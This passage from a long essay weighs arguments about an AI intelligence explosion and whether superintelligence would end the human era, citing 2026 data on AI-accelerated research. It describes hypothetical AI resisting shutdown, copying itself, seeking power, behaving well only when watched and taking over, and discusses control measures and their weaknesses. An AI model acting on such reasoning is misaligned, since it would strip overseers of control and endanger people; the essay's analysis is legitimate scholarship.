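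Machines might also get faster without getting more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this possibility in 1985, and Chalmers calls it a speed explosion. Suppose that engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AIs running on those computers take over the job. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, and the third takes six months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so in theory the AIs would fit infinitely many doublings into four years.

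Chalmers accepts that physics forbids this. In practice the series would break down early. After ten doublings the computers would be 1,024 times as fast, and the remaining doublings would have to happen within about a day and a half. Making an advanced chip takes months, and designers who think faster don't speed up the factory. If the first cycle took two years and manufacturing took a fixed six months of every cycle, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on. Ten of them would take about eight years, and no cycle would be shorter than six months.

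A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but they would work well together. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence had diminishing returns, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### A model of returns to research

Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on its returns, meaning how much further progress a given amount of work yields as the field advances. A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose that AIs do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers, and that the quality of the software determines how much research they get through in a year. Let:

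- *n* be the number of a doubling, so that the first doubling of research speed has *n* = 1;
- *Wₙ* be the amount of research that doubling *n* requires;
- *vₙ* be the speed at which the AIs do research while they work on it, which for simplicity stays constant until they finish;
- *Tₙ* be the time it takes, so that *Tₙ* = *Wₙ* / *vₙ*;
- *d* be the difficulty factor, the number of times as much research each doubling requires as the one before.

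The next doubling requires *d* times as much research, but the AIs now work twice as fast. So:

*Tₙ₊₁* = *d Wₙ* / 2*vₙ* = (*d* / 2) *Tₙ*

If *d* is less than 2, each doubling takes less time than the last and research speeds up. If *d* is more than 2, research slows down. At exactly 2 it doubles at regular intervals. Writing *q* for *d* / 2, the first *n* doublings together take *T₁*(1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*), unless *q* is 1, when they take *n* times *T₁*. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

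| *d* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 times | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| 2 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2.5 | 1.25 times | 7.5 years | 33 years |

In every row, the AIs end up doing research 1,024 times as fast as at the start. With *d* at 1.6, the model allows infinitely many doublings within five years, so it must stop being accurate before then. The speed explosion model must also break down at some point, for the same reason.

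Even the change in the bottom row would be an upheaval. A fixed number of human researchers doing the same work, and never getting faster, would take 2.5 times as long for each doubling as for the last, and more than 6,000 years for ten doublings. Even if AI research gradually slowed down, machines could still far surpass human ability within a lifetime, though people would have longer to react.

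Materialism implies nothing about *d*. Minds could be physical whether *d* is 1.6 or 2.5, so materialism cannot entail an intelligence explosion. It doesn't make the lower figure more likely either, because *d* depends on how quickly researchers use up the good ideas about software.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an explosion have assumed fast growth without enough evidence. He mainly criticizes Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that such an ambitious claim needs strong support, and that experience in other fields points towards diminishing returns. One of his examples is computer chips, where the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling chip density at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers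 as it did in the early 1970s.

This shows that ideas about chips have become harder to find, but an explosion could still happen if the difficulty rises slowly enough. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so an eighteenfold increase is only about 15 percent per doubling, which would make *d* roughly 1.15. If researchers had become twice as productive with every doubling of density, their productivity would have risen much faster than the difficulty.

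Doubling the density of chips might not double the productivity of an AI researcher. Suppose it took five doublings of density to double the speed of research. The difficulty would rise by about 15 percent with each doubling, so it would also double over those five, and progress would continue at a steady pace. If it took more than five doublings, progress would slow down.

Thorstad also cites evidence that in several fields, including chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. The chess result is partly due to the rating scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better, because forecasters have gained about one day of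 useful warning per decade although their computers have become vastly more powerful.

Thorstad is right that neither Good nor Chalmers showed that the returns to AI research would be high enough to cause an intelligence explosion. But past trends in chips and weather forecasting do not show that the returns are too low, because nobody knows how much a given improvement in AI adds to its ability to do research.

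### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training a model, which can occupy expensive chips for anywhere from minutes to months. If thinking takes 80 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 20 percent, researchers who thought infinitely fast would finish only five times faster.

Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, the same chips can run six times as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps a great deal if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but less if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Researchers must then keep testing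 at the largest scale, where each experiment uses most of their chips.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to put numbers on the whole process. Their study, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, starts at the moment when AI can do all AI research and asks how far software could improve without more chips. They considered three main quantities:

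- The initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. They thought it would be between 2 and 32 times.
- The returns to software research, *r*, meaning how many times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.
- How far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

They also accounted for a thousand AIs working side by side accomplishing less than a thousand times as much as one. The simple model's *d* equals 2 to the power of 1/*r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, which means *d* is below 2. Their middle value makes *d* about 1.8, just low enough for progress to accelerate, but the range runs from 1.2 to 5.7. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a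 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would.

These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement about quantities that nobody could yet measure, because no laboratory had fully automated its research. Their range for *r* includes values at which progress slows as well as values at which it explodes. The study is most useful for showing how much depends on *r* and that an acceleration could be large and still run out within a few years.

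### Intelligence as many abilities

Some critics object that "intelligence" isn't a single quantity, so it makes no sense to imagine it exploding. Chalmers replies that the argument works with two specific abilities instead. Systems with more of the first ability, *G*, are proportionately better at creating systems with still more *G*. Programming might be one such ability. The second, *H*, is some other ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. A large enough increase in *G* must produce any given level of *H*. If people can start the process, *G* explodes and *H* eventually follows.

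This is a good answer to the objection, but "eventually" could mean a long time. If a thousandfold increase in programming ability brought only a small improvement in handling physical objects, there might be an explosion in software while robots remained clumsy. AI in 2026 is already better at proving theorems than at doing housework. Chalmers treats the strength of the links between abilities as an open question, but he suspects they are strong enough to make an explosion interesting, partly because a brilliant designer that lacks some ability might still be able to build a machine that has it.

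### A brain in a vat

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Francis Heylighen argued that a machine could not become superintelligent by improving itself in isolation. He held that intelligence grows out of constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and movement, and that a program confined to a computer would have too little of this interaction. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the global brain.

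Most of what AI software research needs to work with is already inside the computer. A program without a body can change a training method, train a small model and check whether it makes fewer errors. Heylighen's objection is stronger for chip manufacturing, medicine and other fields where the facts have to come from outside the computer. His global brain resembles the AI companies of 2026, where people and models work together on the next model. If such a network improved itself faster and faster, that would still be an intelligence explosion, although humans would be part of it at first.

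### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that there is any higher kind of intelligence for machines to reach. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is roughly this:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory.
2. People are "universal explainers". By guessing at explanations and criticising them, they can in principle come to understand anything that can be understood.
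3. Nothing can understand more than everything, so a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory.
4. People can add to their own speed and memory with technology.

Deutsch believes that the first of these points guarantees that some program could think, and that such a program would be a person in the same sense as a human is.

The second point is a conjecture, since nobody has unlimited time to test it. Even if it is true, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A home computer from 1990 could, with enough memory, run any program that a modern data centre runs, but it would be far too slow to train a modern language model. Likewise, a human might be able to work out in a million years whatever a superintelligence works out in an afternoon, and would still lose every contest with it. Deutsch's argument therefore does not count against the speed explosion. It is a stronger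 objection to the claim that machines would have thoughts no human could ever follow, though following them might take a very long time.

### AI at work in AI research

Until 2026, machines did so little AI research that there was almost nothing to measure. In September of that year, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement could affect the figure. Claude's share of the work also differs from the gain in speed. If that 26 percent had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

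METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed of AI progress directly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the speedup was 1.9 times. METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by expanding its training computers faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration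 to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that those using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But both figures could be right if AI sped up only some of the work. If about 45 percent of the work went no faster and the rest went 12 times as fast, all of it together would go about twice as fast.

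In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa tried to infer how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code produced there. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. If each line of code required a fixed amount of thinking, and thinking took half of a researcher's time, then even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold increase suggests that researchers were replacing some of the thinking with code, for instance by testing more ideas. Kwa concluded that individual researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

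The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation of the doubling at Anthropic, noting in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credits that change to AI doing the research, because the AI of 2024 wasn't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic just adopted the same technique later. METR itself thought other causes had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

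A new training technique should raise the pace of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research should keep raising it. OpenAI's pace did stay roughly steady after 2024, as the first explanation predicts. Anthropic's single year of faster progress is too short to distinguish well between these explanations, or to show an explosion, which would require each doubling to take less time than the one before.

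Test scores may also exaggerate the progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. In those records, the length of the tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts had implied. Real work is messier than a test, and a researcher often has to decide what the task is before anyone can start. Epoch AI found no acceleration on only one measure, in which models had just five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools. Companies had not been training models for those conditions.

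### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, the error its models make on unseen text before any later training, show a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

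The feedback of an intelligence explosion could produce a bend like this, but so could other things. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to designing the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did most of the work behind the bend, and its results arrived late.

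The measure has problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this, but he noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Almost all of the difference in ability came from later stages of training. If models can improve that much while the curve stays nearly flat, a steep curve may not mean that abilities are growing seven times as fast. OpenAI also doesn't know the lowest loss that any model could reach. As models approach it, the curve will flatten, even if each small improvement in loss then brings a larger gain in ability.

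### Choosing what to try

AI systems have mastered some of the routine work of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the top score fifteen months later. Fully automating research would also require models to choose which ideas are worth pursuing, a skill researchers call taste.

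Anthropic has tested whether Claude would choose the next step better than the human researcher did at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. These results bear on the objection about experiments, because a researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer chips to make the same discovery. But the test covered only single steps, and a model could be good at choosing those without being good at choosing which project to start.

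Models are worse than human researchers at judging whole research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human and 50 percent by chance. With only 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test counts any disagreement with the experts as a mistake, so it would penalise a model with better judgement than theirs, but nothing suggests that this explains the low scores.

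METR compared the cost of progress by humans and machines. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to less than two in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further improvement of 1 percent takes a person 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, managed about 1 and 1.5 percent, so a human with the same budget would probably have done better. However, people had already found dozens of improvements before the models started, and companies have released much stronger models since the test.

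Estimating *d* itself would require a record of how much research people and machines put into each successive improvement. AI companies have such records but rarely publish them. METR saw some of Anthropic's, including data on the efficiency of its algorithms and on which staff had contributed to its progress. METR found no strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that seemed likely to halt progress within 12 months. It said it was not confident in the conclusion, and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

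## Whether superintelligence would end the human era

If AI research speeds itself up until it produces superintelligence, the human era could still continue. Superintelligent machines might cure diseases and design power stations for whoever asked, while people went on making the decisions. A machine takeover needs four further premises:

1. Some of the machines have goals that conflict with human survival or human control.
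2. They seek power in order to reach those goals.
3. They can prevail over anyone who resists.
4. People do not prevent this, although they could try to by refusing to build such machines, giving them better goals or containing them.

The human era could also end in other ways. Moravec hoped that people would willingly give way to machines, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with them. But most of the recent warnings are about a takeover that nobody chose.

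A single machine might be enough to end the human era. If a hundred companies each ran a system with an independent 1 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent. Real chances would not be independent, because systems with similar training may share a fault, and the other ninety-nine systems might help people stop the first one that misbehaved.

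### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Many people expect a very intelligent machine to be wise and kind as well, and he thinks they are treating machines too much like humans.

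Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. A more intelligent version might count faster or invent better counting equipment, but being better at finding means would not change its goal. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) imagines someone as intelligent as Einstein who wants only to count blades of grass. Such a person would be very odd, but the description contains no contradiction.

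Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

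These claims are about what is possible, not how likely it is. Companies train an AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful rather than choosing its goals at random, so some goals may be far more likely than others. The thesis shows that intelligence alone does not make a machine safe, but it is not an estimate of the danger.

The AIs in Bostrom's examples also have unusually rigid goals. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), notes that Bostrom relies on the possibility of final goals that stay stable and override everything else. People rarely have such goals. A stamp collector can lose interest in stamps, and most people want many conflicting things. An AI trained on human writing might be similar. It could still be dangerous, but the sand counter example would not help much in predicting how.

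### Materialism and moral truth

Someone who believes that God guides history, or that every intellect has a soul drawn towards the good, might expect a superintelligence to be benevolent. A materialist lacks these reasons. The difference is limited, because people who believe in fallen angels already accept that a being can be highly intelligent without being good. Materialism also doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be hostile. It implies only that a machine's goals have physical causes, which could be anything from careful design to a mistake in training.

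Some materialists might expect intelligence to lead to goodness without supernatural help. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and naturalist moral realists add that moral facts are part of the natural world, like facts about health. For example, cruelty might be wrong because of what it does to its victims. A superintelligence that was better than people at discovering other natural facts should also be better at discovering moral facts, and if it acted on them, it would behave well. This is the main objection to the orthogonality thesis.

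A superintelligence might learn moral facts without acting on them. Someone who knows what keeps people healthy could use that knowledge to treat people or to poison them. Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, who defended naturalist moral realism in the 1980s, both allowed that a person could know what was right and not be moved by it. On their view, moral knowledge influences people largely because they already care about others, which a machine might not do. A materialist can therefore believe in moral facts and still accept the orthogonality thesis.

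Other realists think that nobody can fully understand a moral fact without feeling some pull to act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty this understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and skill at planning is what would make a machine dangerous. A realist could answer that a mind far better than ours at physics, history and psychology would probably understand ethics too. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not show that the machine Bostrom describes is impossible.

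Another suggestion is that machines would behave well out of self-interest. In an essay excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Dirk Helbing predicts that thinking machines will eventually follow ethical principles, since they would probably learn that cooperation and diversity are useful. But a machine that cooperates only because cooperation is useful has no reason to continue once it stops being useful. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

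Even a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might end the human era. If the truth were that the universe should contain as much happiness as possible, the machine might replace people with beings that were happier and needed less energy. A future can be good according to some moral theory without having any humans in it, so the human era might end even if the physicist Frank Tipler is right that the singularity must be good.

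### Why harmless goals might lead to power-seeking

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine that only counts sand or plays chess might be harmful. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. His main example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off.

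Suppose the robot always chooses the action that leads to the most games of chess, and that it would play 10,000 more games if it stayed on. Its owner reaches for the switch. If the robot does nothing, it will play no more games. If it resists, with a 1 percent chance of success, it will play 100 more on average. So it will resist, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owner, because its goal gives weight only to chess. According to the transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), such a robot would also break into other computers to copy itself and would steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

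Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He lists staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue an intermediate goal without one, as when they fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other plans. Danaher, writing in Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), adds that the case for danger relies on the unstated premise that some of these intermediate goals are not benign.

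Omohundro also assumes that an advanced machine would have consistent goals to protect. He defends this with the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel because each trip seems like an improvement. A machine able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent that seldom meets anyone trying to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and has less thinking to do.

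### Tasks with an end

The main objection to instrumental convergence is that many tasks are too small to justify seeking power. Drexler (2019) makes this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, using the orthogonality thesis to argue against the usual conclusion that a superintelligence would seek power. If any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superintelligence can have the goal of translating one sentence. A translation system might use deep knowledge of history and chemistry to choose the right word, but acquiring a power station or surviving until next week would not help it translate the sentence. Trying to do either would waste time, and training could penalise the waste.

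Bostrom had already described how a machine with a limited goal might still keep acquiring resources. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it counts them again in case it miscounted. Every check makes it slightly more certain, and if it has no reason to conserve resources, it could keep acquiring more to run further checks. The task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as on the number of paperclips. Drexler includes such limits because people want services to finish without undue cost or delay. Together, the two arguments suggest that a superintelligence need not seek power, but that it might if its task is badly specified.

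Drexler based a different picture of the future, which he called comprehensive AI services, on such tasks. A large collection of systems would each do something, and some would develop new services when people ask for them, so no single machine would need to do everything. An economy can similarly produce both aspirin and aircraft although no single firm makes everything. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it.

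Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own development until it becomes superintelligent. He expects the improvement to come from many tools that help produce better tools, rather than from one agent rewriting itself. An intelligence explosion could then happen without a central machine whose goals might end the human era.

People would still have to guard against systems that gave them misleading advice. Drexler suggests putting the same question to several systems with different training and information, and having others criticise the answers. A conspiracy to mislead would then fail if even one critic refused to join, and each system would have difficulty knowing what the others were doing. This is plausible if the systems are different enough, but systems descended from one model might all make the same mistake without conspiring.

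Drexler does not think a collection of AI services would automatically be safe. Criminals could use the services, and someone could build a dangerous agent with them. He warns that autonomous corporations pursuing profit without constraint could create enormous risks. This is a serious problem for his view, because people would pay for a machine that makes its owner as much money as possible. Drexler thinks the services would meet nearly every legitimate need as well as such an agent could, but an owner might still prefer the agent.

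Drexler had not expected language models to develop as they did, but in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* he judged that his general picture fitted them quite well. The AI agents of 2026 partly fit it. They can spend hours on a programming task, but the task normally ends when the program works. Drexler's argument applies less as people give agents more time, access and freedom to set their own subtasks.

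### Intelligence and power

A machine that seeks power might not get it. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares a conflict with superintelligence to a game against a modern chess program, which easily beats the best human players. The comparison shows how decisive a difference in skill can be, but chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. A grandmaster who started with an extra queen could beat the best program, and people would start out controlling the factories, power stations and armies. Their advantage would shrink as they handed more of these over to machines.

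*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, calls this the weakest part of the argument and says that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly underestimate how easily people could keep control. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist whose essay is in MIRI's collection, once spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East without coming up with a solution, and he is fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. Many problems are hard to solve with intelligence alone because nobody has the necessary information or computing power. However, a machine could take over without solving every problem if it did better than its opponents at the things that decide the contest, such as breaking into computers.

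The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts that a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. If he is right, a takeover by one machine far ahead of its rivals is less likely, but people could still lose control to many machines from many companies that gain power together.

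### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they don't expect it to take control. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool and its effects to spread over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

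In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that the word "intelligence" causes confusion, and they prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it. They admit that chess is an exception, but expect few real-world tasks to be like it. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI did become much better at either, their case would be weaker.

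Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent a takeover mainly by stopping capable systems from gaining power, whatever their goals. Engineers already have many methods for this. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor its actions, make important actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

They also argue that dangerous systems would fail long before anyone trusted them with much. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get control of a steel industry.

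This is a good argument against the fear of a machine too literal-minded to understand what people want, but it is weaker against the fear of one that understands them and behaves well only when watched. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models. They consider it an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. One of the main disagreements in the field is whether these advantages will last as models improve.

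They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against the intentions of its developers or users, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the risk may really be zero and that more research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out a collision. A speculative risk can still be worth investigating, because the astronomers did not know the answer until they had made the measurements.

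The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that people can control AI well enough without aligning its goals with their own. Events in computer security lend this objection some support, since most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor list are software, which AI is now good at breaking into. Their forecast of slow adoption also looks doubtful in at least one important field, software development, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this does not show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. As of June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still described AI on their website as transformative but normal.

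### Lanier on responsibility

Besides his doubts about software, Lanier had a moral objection to the forecast. At the end of his manifesto, he wrote that particular people who do particular things will be responsible for whatever happens. He saw no difference between "machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", and he called the habit of treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

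He is right that a forecast can affect what it predicts. If engineers believe that somebody will build a dangerous machine whatever they do, they have less reason to refuse to build it. His point also applies to companies that blame an algorithm for decisions they chose to hand over to it. But people can be responsible for something they can no longer control, as the builders of a badly designed dam are when it bursts.

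Besides making the moral point, Lanier described three ways in which tiny robots might spread everywhere. They might run old software such as Linux, evolve as slowly as living things, or do new things quickly but depend on humans. He concluded that humans would be in control in all three cases. He left out the case that worried the forecasters, in which robots do new things quickly without depending on humans. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to stay brittle, which is now much less certain.

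### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, make the best-known case that superintelligence would end the human era. A review in Lawfare quotes their thesis, that if anyone builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die. Their argument is roughly this:

1. No law of physics prevents machines from becoming far more intelligent than people.
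2. Engineers do not design the goals of a modern AI. They grow it, by using training to adjust billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody understands.
3. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training while having goals that lead to something very different elsewhere.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the world's resources, and little reason to leave enough for people.
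5. It would win any conflict.

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares summed up the gap between training and goals as "You don't get what you train for." He gave the example of our ancestors, who evolved a liking for sweet and fatty foods that helped them eat well in their environment. Technology later gave people more options, such as Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what they liked and what was good for them became a large one. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way when AI becomes more powerful.

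The analogy shows that this can happen, but not that the result must be lethal. Developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and try again with a better method. Humans have also kept much of what evolution selected for, such as love for their children. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small mismatch in goals would be fatal, because a superintelligence would arrange the world to suit its own goals and the best arrangement would almost certainly not include people. That follows more easily if its goals are unlimited, which Drexler disputes.

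Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the idea that people can learn from early failures. They compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. Tests on weaker systems can reveal many faults, but the first system able to take over would be in a new situation, and a mistake then could leave no chance to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long series of small increases in trust, with no single launch. The disagreement is partly about speed, so faster progress in AI research would strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

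In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that their own critics accuse them of destroying the world. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense. If good behaviour by today's models does not count against the theory, it is hard to see what would. One possible test is whether researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internals and find that those goals stay the same as the model becomes more capable.

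The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This is a fair warning. If "superintelligence" means a machine that can steer the world to any outcome, it can certainly defeat people, but whether anyone can build one is a much harder question. If it only means a machine that is better than people at intellectual work, it is much easier to believe in, but we need a separate argument that it would defeat people.

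### Warnings based on training

The claim that physics allows superintelligent machines is the step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that depends most on materialism. A dualist who thinks no machine will ever be conscious could still agree that training gives AI systems unintended goals, and could worry just as much about the consequences.

The same is true of a January 2026 warning by Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. In *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don’t work 100%* (Stiennon 2026), he considers the AI already in use powerful enough to transform the economy and politics. He thinks developers probably will not have fixed the failings of current alignment methods before AI takes on more important roles. People can check how reliable these methods are by giving trained models instructions and recording how often they disobey, without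 first agreeing on what a mind is.

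## Whether the predictions rest on dualism or religion instead

Lanier blamed the forecasts on materialism, but some critics trace them to ideas that materialists usually reject. Several philosophers and literary scholars think that anyone who hopes to move a mind into a computer is treating the mind as separate from the body, as dualists do. Scholars of religion think that Moravec and Kurzweil inherited the outline of their story from Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. If either group is right, Lanier held Dawkins and Dennett responsible for ideas that came from elsewhere.

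### Moravec's brain transfer

Uploading means moving a person's mind to a computer, usually by emulating that person's brain. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, imagined a robot surgeon doing this to a patient who stays awake throughout:

1. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that models what the clump does.
2. Fine connections give the program the same inputs as the real neurons, so the surgeon and the patient can check that the outputs match.
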